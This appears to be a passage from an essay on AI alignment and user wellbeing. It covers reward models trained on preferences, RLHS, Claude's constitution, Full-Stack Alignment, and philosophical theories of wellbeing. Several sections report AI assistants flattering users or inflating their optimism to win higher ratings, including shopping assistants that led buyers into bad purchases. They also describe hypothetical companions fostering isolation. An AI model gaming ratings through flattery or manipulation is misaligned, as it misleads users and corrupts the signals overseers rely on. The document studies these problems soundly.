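Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target even without flattery. They begin with how AI researchers model choice. The usual assumption is that each option c has some value to the person, its utility U(c), and that people choose better options more often, though not always:

P(c) ∝ e^(βU(c))

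The number β sets how reliably the person chooses the better option. When β is zero, choices are random, and as it grows, the chance of a mistake approaches zero. With two options and β equal to 1, this becomes the Bradley–Terry formula used for reward models.

The formula allows for random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. Suppose a candid reply is worth 1 unit more to users than a flattering one, but praise makes a reply look 2 units better than it is. The flattering reply then seems 1 unit better, and raters choose it about 73% of the time. A reward model trained on their choices will give it the higher score.

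Real ratings do follow features other than the quality of the advice. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was more strongly associated with ratings than any other feature. Replies one standard deviation longer than average scored 5.56 points higher, while replies one standard deviation more relevant to the question scored 3.69 points higher. Longer replies may sometimes be more useful, so not all of the association with length is error, but a reward model cannot separate the error from the rest.

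Tan and colleagues also object that some preferences don't exist yet. A person deciding between a poor democracy and a rich dictatorship may find neither better without considering them equal. A reward model has to give each option a number, so it treats one as better or the two as tied. Tan and colleagues think a single score can work well enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade price against quality, but they doubt that it can guide an assistant in other areas of someone's life.

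People's preferences also change. Some changes come from learning, and an AI could allow for these by considering what the user would want if she knew more. Tan and colleagues call this a partial solution, because some changes don't make a person better informed. Someone who takes up religion may come to value different things without having been mistaken before. Someone in an oppressive marriage may stop wanting what she can't have. An AI told to satisfy such a person's preferences would still have to decide whether to follow the earlier ones or the later ones.

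Tan and colleagues would instead train assistants to meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits when it is unsure what the user wants, helps her think through hard choices without pretending to know the answer, and sometimes puts her values ahead of her latest request. The user still has a great deal of authority, but someone has to decide when a request conflicts with her values, and Tan and colleagues think society must settle the standards collectively.

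Defenders of following users' preferences can reply that most of the evidence against it concerns ratings people give on the spot. They don't have to assume that a click made two seconds after reading a compliment expresses what a person wants from life. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) reviews psychology and economics research suggesting that quick judgements rely on obvious cues such as fluency, while later judgements can also reflect results, missed opportunities and longer-term goals. If that is right, developers should collect better evidence of what users want before they give up on preferences.

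The reply works well against the experiments on flattery, but less well against the objection that some preferences are incomplete or change without any gain in knowledge, because waiting doesn't settle which of a person's preferences should count.

### Delayed ratings

The simplest fix is to ask users how good a reply was after they have had time to act on it. The developer stores the conversation and trains on this later rating instead of the immediate one. If a user asked for a script for requesting a pay rise, the developer might wait two weeks before asking.

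For this to work, the user must remember whether she followed the script and how the meeting went, though the developer can show her the original reply. She must also judge how much the script affected the outcome. She may rate a good script badly because her boss was in a bad mood, or credit a useless one because he was in a good mood.

Time alone may not reveal a mistake. If an AI convinces a user that her sister caused their quarrel, she may be just as pleased with the advice a month later, because she still hasn't heard her sister's side. Repeated use didn't put people off flattery in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, where participants in the sycophantic group felt increasingly well understood by the AI.

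### Ratings after the consequences

A more demanding method is to show raters the outcome of the AI's advice before they rate it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with simulated outcomes in *RLHS*. They reason that a person who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, so the AI can raise its rating by making her too optimistic. If she sees the outcome first, false optimism no longer helps the AI.

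They trained shopping assistants in a simulated market:

1. A simulated customer needs a product with some feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see the specifications of three products, but the customer can't.
2. The customer talks to the assistant and decides whether to buy one of them.
3. A language model simulates the result, such as the customer finding out whether the television has 8K.
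4. A simulated rater compares two such episodes with the results in view, and the assistant learns from the rater's choice.

To check the results, the researchers scored each decision by a fixed rule. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8.

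Liang and colleagues then tested the trained assistants on 200 people, who rated the service before and after finding out whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average decision score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

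People gave the two assistants almost the same immediate ratings, although one of them led people into bad purchases. This is good evidence that when advice has a clear result, people rate the assistant more accurately once they have seen that result.

Advice about life rarely has such a clear result. The researchers told participants which feature to look for, so nobody had to work out what they wanted. Someone rating a simulated divorce would see the outcome in front of her, so she wouldn't need to remember anything. But she would have to know how much she would mind living alone, which she may never have tried.

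The simulation also depends on wellbeing science, which relying on preferences was supposed to avoid. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator can help, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by lying about the television. But a simulator that has learned a false claim about what makes people happy, as in the gratitude journal example, will predict the wrong outcomes. Waiting for real consequences avoids this error, but it takes longer and again relies on users to judge what caused what.

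### Reflective endorsement

Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of an interaction or habit after they have had time to think about it. It is well suited to judging habits that build up over many conversations. A developer could show a user that she has asked 40 times this month whether a friend is angry with her, give her a few days to think, and then ask whether she wants the AI to keep answering in the same way. Training would then favour the patterns that users approve of.

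A written record helps here because people may not remember how often they do something. But the user still has to understand why she keeps asking for reassurance and answer honestly even if the answer embarrasses her. Some people may reject the habit because it sounds bad in a summary, even though the reassurance helped them.

A deeper problem arises if the AI has changed the person doing the reflecting. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a system can satisfy people's preferences by respecting their agency or by shaping what they come to want, and that we can't tell which from satisfaction alone. The same is true of endorsement. After months of flattery from an AI, a user might find her friends hard work and sincerely approve of spending more evenings with it. A developer could ask her again after a few weeks without the AI, or compare her answer with what she wanted before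 she started using it. If the answers differ, none is automatically the right one, since people also change for good reasons.

### Goals set in advance

Users can also tell the AI what they want before they are tempted. Someone who wants to stop contacting an ex-partner might ask the AI to refuse any request after midnight to draft a message to him. The developer could then grade replies by whether they followed the instruction. This repair relies on user authority more directly than the other three, because the developer doesn't have to infer the user's wishes from a rating.

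The AI can store the goal so the user doesn't have to remember it, but she still has to predict what she will want later, and the stored goal may go out of date. She could decide in advance how to cancel it, for example by allowing herself to lift the midnight rule at any time during the day. This wouldn't fully resolve the conflict between Monday's wish for a coach and Thursday's wish to be left alone, but it would let her decide how to handle it.

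People may also misjudge what matters to them. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), users ranked urgency as the most important factor in their preferences, but it had almost no relation to their choices. The effort a task required predicted their choices best, with a correlation of about 0.6. Users ranked effort almost as high as urgency, with average ranks of 2.18 and 2.06. But an assistant that took their stated priorities literally would have given urgency great weight, even though it hardly affected what they chose.

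Specific instructions are safer than general priorities because they require less self-knowledge. A user can ask for the midnight rule if she knows just that she sends messages at night and regrets them in the morning. She would need to know far more about herself to tell an AI how much to value her independence against her relationships.

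## The case for norms of care and preventing harm

Few people will give a model instructions like the midnight rule, so developers still have to decide how it should treat users who give it none. Two proposals would settle this without measuring anyone's wellbeing. One is to train the model on shared norms about how to treat people well, much as parents teach children to be kind. The other is to train it only to avoid clear harms, such as worsening a delusion, encouraging self-harm or making someone dependent on it.

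### Norms of care in Claude's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, relies mainly on norms. It says Claude should consider a user's immediate request, deeper goals, unstated standards, right to make their own decisions, and wellbeing. Wellbeing here means the user's "long-term flourishing" and not just their immediate interests. For example, if a user says his boss will fire him unless his code works, Claude should help with the code and might also consider whether to mention his stress.

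Askell and colleagues don't define flourishing or choose a scale to measure it. They judge reliance by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and Claude can simply write it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence isn't in their interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

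For everything else, they point Claude to "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a positive presence in someone's life. People often see flattery, manipulation, fostering isolation and enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive. They see paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, and they recognise honesty, encouraging genuine connection and supporting someone's growth as signs of care.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done if that is false, but it can say that hindsight creates a clarity the owner didn't have at the time, and that grief reflects how much they cared. People can see why this is a decent answer without a theory of happiness. Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads the team shaping Claude's character, explained the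 approach in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* (Valentine, 2026), saying that developers should at least teach models to be good in the way people teach each other.

Developers still have to turn these norms into a training signal. Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to write practice conversations and suitable replies, and to rank possible replies to the same message. Training on those rankings works much like training on human ratings, except that the rankings reflect a model's interpretation of the constitution. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes.

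Anthropic also prefers judgement to fixed rules, partly because of how training generalises. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the user, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person. They describe this as their current understanding and report no experiment on that rule. Their concern is plausible, though, because OpenAI's researchers found that training on health conversations changed behaviour in other areas.

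### Thick values and social roles

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, doubt that written principles are enough. They imagine a student who wants answers to a take-home exam from a model instructed to be helpful. The model could decide that helping means giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts, and the word "helpful" doesn't settle which. They make the same complaint about OpenAI's Model Spec and earlier constitutions. Anthropic's newer constitution explains the reasons for much of its guidance, which answers part of the complaint. But nobody can tell from the text whether a model has learned the reasons or only the phrases.

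Edelman and colleagues propose replacing unstructured text with "thick" models of value, which record why something matters to a person and how it relates to their other values. A list of preferences can show that someone puts career above relationships, but not whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. If a user mentions healthy living, an AI using a thick model might find that he wants to enjoy being active, not to get the best possible blood test results. Social roles matter too, because people often decide what to do by asking what suits their role. An AI guided by its role as a student's tutor would have a reason to explain the concepts and withhold the answers.

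The "full stack" in the title is the set of institutions around a model. Edelman and colleagues argue that a well-behaved model won't be enough if the company around it rewards the wrong thing, so they want to align the institutions as well. For example, a user's wish for connection becomes daily active users for the platform, then advertising views, then quarterly revenue.

Their best-developed example is a method called Moral Graph Elicitation:

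1. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.
2. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply. Someone who begins with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" may, after reflection, care about whether the girl can consult trusted mentors.
3. Participants judge whether a person would become wiser by following one such value over another in that situation.
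4. The researchers join these judgements into a graph and look for the values that people consider wisest. A developer could then use the winners to write or select replies.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is impressive for a question about abortion, but it is evidence that people accept the procedure, not that the girl would be better off. Edelman and colleagues also describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

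### The asymmetry argument

People who disagree about what makes a life good seem to agree more about what ruins one. A hedonist, a preference theorist and a believer in objective goods might give a young pianist different advice about whether to sacrifice her social life for her career. But suppose she became convinced that her neighbours were broadcasting her thoughts. She would be terrified, unable to pursue what she wanted, and cut off from the truth and from her friends. All three would call that a disaster, so a developer can train an AI to help prevent such harm without choosing between their theories.

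Severe harms are also easier to detect than small benefits. A suicide attempt is a distinct event with a date, whereas a half-point rise in life satisfaction may be noise. And a company is more justified in stopping its product from injuring people than in steering a billion of them towards its own idea of a good life.

However, the argument compares extreme harms with ordinary goods. People also agree about many goods. Hardly anyone thinks it is bad to have close friends. People start to disagree when they have to trade one good for another, such as time with friends for time practising the piano. Preventing harm can involve trade-offs too. If a drug stops a painter's delusions but dulls her imagination, people will disagree about whether she is better off.

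So the agreement comes mostly from how severe the examples are. A developer can still draw up a short list of outcomes that every account condemns, but adding milder harms makes the list more controversial. Askell and colleagues list only seven absolute bans for Anthropic's Claude, including serious help with biological weapons and attacks on power grids. None covers delusion, self-harm or dependence in a user. Anthropic leaves those to Claude's judgement and to default behaviours that can vary with the setting.

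### Heavy but contented use of an AI companion

Suppose a retired man talks to an AI companion for four hours every evening. He sleeps well, pays his bills and calls these the best hours of his day. He sees his old friends less than he used to and doesn't miss them.

Whether the companion harms him depends on what "dependence" means. If it means distress or loss of control, he isn't dependent. If it means that the AI has taken the place of people, he probably is. If it means reliance he wouldn't endorse on reflection, someone has to ask him, and a year with the companion may have shaped his answer. Each definition favours a different account of wellbeing, so the asymmetry argument hasn't avoided the disagreement it was meant to avoid.

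In Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, people's approach to AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than the amount they used Claude. Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the results, adds that over a third sometimes used AI out of habit rather than need, yet 69% said they could easily go a day without it. These are associations among one company's users, so they can't show that deliberate use makes anyone happier, but they suggest that a simple time limit would restrict many people who are fine.

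A contented user may also be harmed in ways he can't see. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The fourteen-day group spent more time socialising and became slightly less lonely, and the difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after they went back to AI. Most had used AI mainly for productivity, and some now asked other people for the help they would have sought from ChatGPT. Since few were using AI for companionship, the result may not apply to the retired man. Giving up his companion might make him less lonely, or it might only take away the part of the day he enjoys most.

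A developer who trains only against clear harms will probably leave the man alone. That seems a reasonable default, since the evidence of harm is weak and he can state what he wants. But in this case, the developer is deferring to his preferences.

Norms of care support a slightly fuller answer. A good friend would occasionally ask him about his old friends and drop the subject if he wasn't interested. Asking would do little harm if he is fine and might help if he isn't. Anthropic lets companies build companion apps in which Claude takes on a relationship persona within the bounds of honesty, but Claude is still supposed to care about the user's life outside the app.

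### The charge of cultural narrowness

Norms of care may reflect one culture's idea of the good life. Suppose a woman asks whether to take a job abroad although her parents expect her to stay and look after them. A model trained to favor autonomy may reply, "What do *you* want?" Many people would find that the obvious question, but others would find it biased because it treats her duty to her parents as one more preference.

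This criticism could apply to Anthropic's constitution. Askell and colleagues refer to what "we" see as corrosive or disrespectful, and they want Claude to foster independent thinking and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. According to *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's previous constitution listed principles from sources that included the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and non-Western perspectives, whereas the new one contains very few specific values. Where the constitution doesn't specify values, a model has to rely on its own understanding of care, which it learned largely from its training text. GPT models' answers to World Values Survey questions resembled those of people in rich Western countries, and prompting the models to answer as people from other cultures only partly corrected this.

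Defenders can reply that norms against flattery, manipulation and isolating someone from their family are not unique to California. A model given the woman's circumstances can also ask what she thinks she owes her parents. And people from other traditions can criticize a published norm. Navon, for example, has reviewed the constitution from the standpoint of Jewish ethics and proposed revisions. Wellbeing scores don't avoid the problem either, since many of the scales have a Western bias.

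The reply works better for prohibitions than for ideals. Most cultures condemn cheating a lonely person, but they differ more over what "supporting a person's growth" means for a daughter with elderly parents. The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* recommends tying the constitution's undefined ethical terms to human rights law. Critics would then have a firmer text to argue from, but Claude couldn't work out from human rights law what to say to the daughter.

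The moral graph study surveyed only Americans, and wider consultation might help more. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer spoke with Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages about their hopes and fears. The interviews show that a company could ask people in many countries what a caring reply looks like, although they weren't about the constitution and Claude users aren't a representative sample of humanity.

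### Norms that nobody has tested

Accumulated wisdom includes mistakes. Some proverbs contradict each other, such as "absence makes the heart grow fonder" and "out of sight, out of mind." The belief that gratitude journals help people would also pass for wisdom, even if it were false. Askell and colleagues report no trial in which users of a model trained on these norms fared better than users of another model.

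Norms such as honesty can be justified partly without evidence that they improve wellbeing. Many people think it wrong to deceive a grieving pet owner even if the lie would cheer her up, so a survey showing that lies raise mood wouldn't refute the norm of honesty. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, flattery had no detectable effect on emotional wellbeing. On that evidence, a developer who cared only about wellbeing scores would have little reason to object to flattery, but one who values honesty still would.

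This defence doesn't cover every norm on Anthropic's list, because some of them describe effects on the user's life. A person who grades replies needs different information for each:

| Norm | What the grader has to know |
|---|---|
| Don't flatter | Whether the praise fits the work |
| Don't moralise | Whether the user wanted a moral opinion |
| Don't foster isolation | Whether the user sees less of other people because of the AI |
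| Don't enable unhealthy patterns | Which habits do damage over months |
| Support the person's growth | Whether the user becomes more capable, and in ways that matter |

A careful reader can usually tell from the conversation whether a response flatters or moralises. Whether it meets the remaining norms depends on what happens afterwards, and a wrong prediction may lead a model to encourage "genuine connection" with a sister the user has good reason to avoid.

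### A model that only avoids harm

Suppose a reply scores −1 if a judge finds a harm from the developer's list and 0 otherwise. A thoughtful answer to someone whose mother has died scores 0, and so does "I'm sorry to hear that. Is there anything else?" Training on this reward therefore doesn't favor the thoughtful answer. The developer needs another signal to choose between harmless replies, usually raters' preferences, which tend to favor flattery.

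Supporters of harm prevention may say that they meant it only as a limit, and that helpfulness can come from elsewhere. That is sensible, but their view then supplements the other proposals rather than competing with them. Most conversations involve no danger, so the training signal for helpfulness would determine most of what users read.

A strict limit can also make a model cold. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending it the same message and choose the best policy for all of them. Suppose the message is "I just want to vent, please don't send me to a therapist", and ten of the users are in danger. A model trained only to avoid harm would recommend therapy to everyone, because it doesn't count annoying the other 990 as a harm. Anthropic instead lets users turn off such suggestions when there are no signs of risk. Some of the ten won't show any signs, but Anthropic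 accepts that danger because it doesn't regard an unhelpful reply as automatically safe. People who feel brushed off, including some of the ten, may stop talking.

### How much wellbeing science each view still needs

Preventing harm relies more on clinical research than on research into happiness. To avoid worsening the pianist's delusion, a developer has to know whether gentle doubt works better than flat contradiction, which is a psychiatric question. Clinicians disagree too, but the developer doesn't need to know whether gratitude journals raise life satisfaction. Developers need broader wellbeing science more as the harms they try to prevent extend from psychosis and suicide to loneliness and overuse.

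Norms of conduct, such as honesty, need the least evidence. A developer can train on them now, and a failed replication in positive psychology would be no reason to stop. Norms about effects do need evidence, even if they sound traditional. Edelman and colleagues face this problem in their proposal for markets, where intermediaries would pay AI companies according to how much the companies contribute to customers' flourishing. This requires a measure of flourishing that is hard to manipulate, and they leave open how to build one.

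Judging whether reliance is unhealthy takes both facts and values. A trial could randomly assign people like the retired man to a month without their companion, then measure whether they call their friends, how lonely they feel, and whether they want the companion back. If they were less lonely but still wanted it back, the developer would have to decide which result mattered more.

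## Where the accounts of wellbeing give a model different instructions

If the retired man were less lonely after a month without his companion but still wanted it back, a hedonist and a preference theorist could disagree about whether the month had done him good, and better data wouldn't settle the disagreement. Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades, and their arguments depend on things that happen in ordinary chats, such as a kind lie or a person wanting less because of their circumstances.

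### Pleasure and the experience machine

*The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) describes an imaginary machine that can give people any experience they like. Someone floats in a tank while scientists stimulate her brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses her experiences beforehand, but while she is in the tank she believes they are real. If wellbeing consists in pleasure, and the machine offers more of it than her own life would, she would be better off plugging in.

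Nozick expects most people to refuse, for three reasons. They want to do things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality that other people didn't construct.

In 1989 he added a more familiar case. Few parents would want their child to have a very satisfying life that depended on deception, in which her friends sneered at her paintings behind her back and her husband had secret affairs. If she never found out, a hedonist would have to rate this life as highly as one that felt the same but involved no deception.

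Many people take Nozick's experience machine as an argument for the preference account, since a woman who wants to write a novel doesn't get what she wants by hallucinating that she has written one. Nozick rejects that reading because he thinks contact with reality is "important whether or not we desire it". That view puts him closer to the objective-list account.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, hedonists reply best when they try to explain why people recoil from the experience machine. People who chase pleasure directly tend to miss it, because they can't lose themselves in a game while checking how much they are enjoying it. Someone who believes that novels and friendships matter in themselves will probably enjoy them more. So even if only pleasure is good for people, hedonists should expect them to hold convictions that make them refuse the machine.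 This explanation makes the refusal weaker evidence against hedonism, but it gives no separate reason to think the convictions are false.

It would also lead a hedonist to train a model to help people with their novels and friendships, and not to keep asking whether they feel good. *Happiness*, part of the AI Safety Book textbook, raises the worry that a powerful AI told to increase happiness might stimulate people's pleasure centres directly, which is known as wireheading. The same reasoning doesn't rule this out, because an electrode works whether or not the person is absorbed in anything.

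### Desires about strangers and desires that adapt

The preference account has the opposite problem, because people want things that have little to do with their own lives. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines meeting a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease. Parfit strongly wants the stranger to recover, but they never meet again, and he never learns that the stranger is later cured. If wellbeing is getting what one wants, the cure made Parfit's life go better, which is hard to believe.

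Parfit's solution is to count only desires about one's own life, a view he calls the Success Theory. He illustrates it with a parent in exile who can get no news of his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, that isn't bad for the parent. But if the children's lives go wrong because he brought them up badly, that is bad for him even though he never knows, because he wanted to be a good parent.

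Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, thinks that counting only people's desires about their own lives excludes too much. A football fan may want her team to win as much as she wants most things in her own life, and a win seems good for her even though it isn't about her life. According to Heathwood, philosophers still have no generally accepted solution to the problem of remote desires.

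A developer would face the same problem if it scored a model on how many of its users' wishes come true. Suppose a user gets help with a petition to save a forest abroad and then forgets about it, and the forest survives. The help may have been worth giving, but it seems wrong to count the forest's survival as a gain in her wellbeing. Counting only outcomes that users find out about would exclude this case, but it would also exclude every deception they never discover, which the preference account handles better than hedonism does.

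Other desires are suspect because of how people came to have them. An adaptive preference is one a person forms by adjusting to poor options, as when a wife in an oppressive marriage stops wanting what she can't have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a milder, related case of an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. When someone offers him work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, he has no idea what either life would be like, so he stays. He gets what he wants, but he might have been better off outside.

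The usual reply is to count what the monk would want if he knew all the relevant facts. That resolves his case in theory, but a developer can't observe what a fully informed user would want. The approach also has odd results. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who understands all her options and still wants to spend her life counting blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would be best for her, while others think the case proves that informed desires can miss what is good.

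Heathwood gives a bolder reply, using an example he calls the Brand-New Life. A billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want them all. Once you had the new desires, the new life would satisfy more of your desires than your present one does. Heathwood accepts that it would be the better life for you, though he thinks you could reasonably turn it down. The alternative is to judge every possible life by what you want now. On that view, a man who has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine would gain nothing from trying it, even if he came to love it.

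His position is consistent, but it would let a company whose app had reshaped lonely users' wants say that it had improved their lives.

### Goods that leave a person cold

Objective-list theorists avoid these problems because they don't let desires decide what is good. Parfit suggests that the good things might include knowledge, moral goodness, the development of one's abilities and being a good parent, and that the bad things might include deception and manipulation. *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (Fletcher, 2013) proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Fletcher's list omits knowledge and parenthood, so a developer who wants to train for objective goods still has to choose which ones.

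The standard objection is that a person may not care about a listed good. The contented recluse doesn't want friends, and it seems high-handed to insist that his life is worse without them. Many philosophers accept some version of a "resonance constraint", which says that something can make a person better off only if she favours it, or would favour it if she were rational and informed.

One way to meet the constraint is to combine the accounts. Parfit describes a composite view on which people benefit from having knowledge, love or beauty in their lives while strongly wanting them, and neither enjoyment nor a listed good is worth much alone. On this view, the recluse would gain little from unwanted friends. The view also implies that a life spent enjoying worthless things has little value, which many hedonists would reject.

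Fletcher replies that several of the goods already involve a person's attitudes. Friendship consists partly of affection, so nobody can have a friendship and feel nothing for the friend. Hedonists also count some things as good for people who don't want them. If an ascetic avoids pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul, a hedonist must say that any pleasure he feels is still good for him. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the recluse is missing something. To show that, a list theorist has to rely on the judgement that friendship is good, which the recluse may not share.

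Even if the recluse is missing something, a model shouldn't necessarily push him towards it. Fletcher points out that the fact that something would be good for a person doesn't give others permission to force it on him. A developer could believe that the recluse needs friends and still train the model to leave the subject alone.

### A widower's letters

A widower pastes in letters his late wife wrote to her sister and asks a model whether she was happy with him. The letters show fairly clearly that she wasn't.

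A hedonist would have the model say she was, if he will never find out and the truth would only hurt him. A preference theorist needs to know what he wants. If he wants the truth, then on Parfit's Success Theory a kind lie harms him even if he never discovers it. If he wants comfort, he may prefer the lie. The model can hardly ask, because "Would you want to know if she wasn't?" gives the answer away. A theorist who follows Parfit's list would have the model tell him the truth gently, since being deceived is bad for him whatever he wants. Fletcher's six goods don't settle whether the model should lie, because he lists only what makes a life better and sets aside what makes it worse.

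All of the accounts would support telling the widower the truth if he had asked about a lump in his neck, or if the sister was likely to tell him what the letters meant. They also disagree less about how to train a model than about what it should say in a single conversation. If people knew that a model lied to comfort widowers about their marriages, widowers couldn't rely on its reassurance even when it was true. So a hedonist training a model for millions of users has a reason to make it honest that wouldn't apply if she were comforting one friend.

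### An enjoyable companion

A hedonist would let the retired man keep talking to the companion for four hours a night unless his old friends would give him more pleasure over the years, or he would be miserable if the company closed the service. Nozick wouldn't necessarily object, because the man, unlike someone in the tank, knows what he is talking to. Nozick also allows that some pleasures from a machine would be acceptable "in limited doses", though four hours a night is a large dose.

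Preference theorists disagree among themselves about such habits. Parfit imagines injecting someone with a drug that gives no pleasure but makes him wake each morning with an intense desire for another dose, which he can always have. If wellbeing were the sum of satisfied desires, the injection would make him better off, because it gives him one more strong desire, which he satisfies every day. Parfit finds this absurd. He would count only "global" desires, which are about one's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole, such as most people's desire not to be an addict.

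Heathwood doubts that the example makes sense. Someone who badly wants an injection and knows he is getting it would surely enjoy it, so the habit looks more like drinking coffee in the morning. The companion is closer to Heathwood's coffee than to Parfit's drug, since the man enjoys it. It may even pass Parfit's test, but to find out, someone would have to ask whether he endorses these evenings on reflection, not just whether he wants to chat tonight.

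An objective list theorist would say that he lacks friendship and would want the model to encourage him to ring someone. But nagging him into visits he resents wouldn't give him friendship as Fletcher understands it.

On all three accounts, the companion should not sulk when the user goes out or hint that his friends don't care about him. A hedonist would object because the friends are a likely source of pleasure, a preference theorist because the sulking would work against the user's own wishes, and a list theorist because manipulation is bad for people in itself.

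### A language someone else speaks for you

A woman wants a model to translate every message between her and her Brazilian mother-in-law. Learning Portuguese would take her years.

Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which produces any effect on the world that a person would have produced. He was most disturbed by all these machines' "living of our lives for us". The translation is less extreme, but after ten years of it the woman might have a warm correspondence with her mother-in-law but still be unable to talk to her over lunch.

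A hedonist would have the model translate the message, unless the pleasure of those lunches would outweigh the tedium of learning verbs. A preference theorist would too, unless the woman had said that she wanted to learn the language, in which case her wish for a translation tonight would compete with what she wants for the next ten years. A list theorist might have the model teach her a little each time, since Parfit lists the development of one's abilities and Fletcher lists achievement. But Fletcher also lists friendship, and a quick translation may bring the two women closer tonight, so a list theorist has to weigh these goods against each other before instructing the model.

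All the accounts of wellbeing imply that the model should translate at once if the mother-in-law is writing from a hospital. They also imply that it should fill in most tax forms, because few people would be better off for doing it themselves.

Some psychologists expect such agreement to be normal. In *The problem with 'happiness'*, a National Geographic article (Bradford, 2025), Sonja Lyubomirsky says that happiness and other parts of a good life, such as meaning and engagement, "almost always go together". If so, a developer will rarely have to choose between the accounts. But that pattern comes from people who mostly had to make friends to have company and learn a language to use it. An AI can provide company without friends, or write messages in a language the user hasn't learned, so the accounts may disagree more often about its users than about the people in past surveys.

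### Alexandrova's contextualism

Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science who wrote *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017), questions whether the accounts are all about the same thing. She holds that "wellbeing" means different things in different contexts, so no single measure can serve them all. On the same day, a patient recovering from a hip operation can truthfully tell her nurse that she is doing well and a friend that she is doing badly, because the nurse is asking about pain and walking, while the friend may be asking about her marriage.

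According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think a single account of wellbeing applies to everyone whose life can go well or badly. Some of their critics want one theory for children and another for adults. In Alexandrova's view, the standard of wellbeing can change even for the same person, such as when they go from a hospital ward to a restaurant.

Her view suggests that a developer should stop looking for a general wellbeing score and choose a measure for each use. A physiotherapy assistant could aim to reduce pain and improve movement, and a language tutor could aim to increase what students can say without help. These goals are much easier to define than a good life. Opponents can reply that the nurse uses the word in its ordinary sense and is only asking about the part of the patient's life she is responsible for, but who is right makes little practical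 difference for a specialised tool.

The lack of a single measure of wellbeing matters more for a general assistant than for a specialized one. A user who asks for help with insomnia may really be asking about her marriage, so someone has to decide which context she is in and which measure applies. And if a new version of the model is a better tutor but a worse companion, separate measures aren't enough for the developer to decide whether to release it.

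### Scores for three policies

Suppose a developer is choosing how a model should treat people who rely on it heavily. Under policy A, the model keeps them company as warmly as it can. Under policy B, it pushes them to see other people and do more for themselves. Policy C is like B, except that the model asks first and drops the subject if they aren't interested. The developer scores each policy out of ten for pleasure, satisfied preferences and objective goods. The scores are invented.

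| Policy | Pleasure | Preferences | Objective goods | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7.0 | 6.7 |

With equal weights, C comes first, then B, then A. If the developer gives pleasure a weight of 0.5, preferences 0.3 and objective goods 0.2, A comes first, then C, then B. From there, moving only 0.025 from pleasure to objective goods ties A and C at 6.75, and nobody could defend a weight to that precision.

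One result doesn't depend on the weights. C scores at least as high as B on every count, so the developer can drop B.

Even equal weights are not entirely neutral, because their effect depends on the units. If the developer had scored pleasure out of 30, A would get 27 and C would get 18, and adding up the three scores would favour A by 36 to 33. Choosing the right scale requires knowing how much pleasure is worth as much as one point of friendship.

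T. M. Scanlon doubts that any theory will provide such an exchange rate. He thinks a theory of wellbeing would have to explain what its different elements have in common and how to compare them, and that the answers depend too much on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people make these comparisons all the time, such as when they consider a well-paid job far from their friends and family. That is true, but a person can turn down the job without being able to quantify how the salary compares with friendship.

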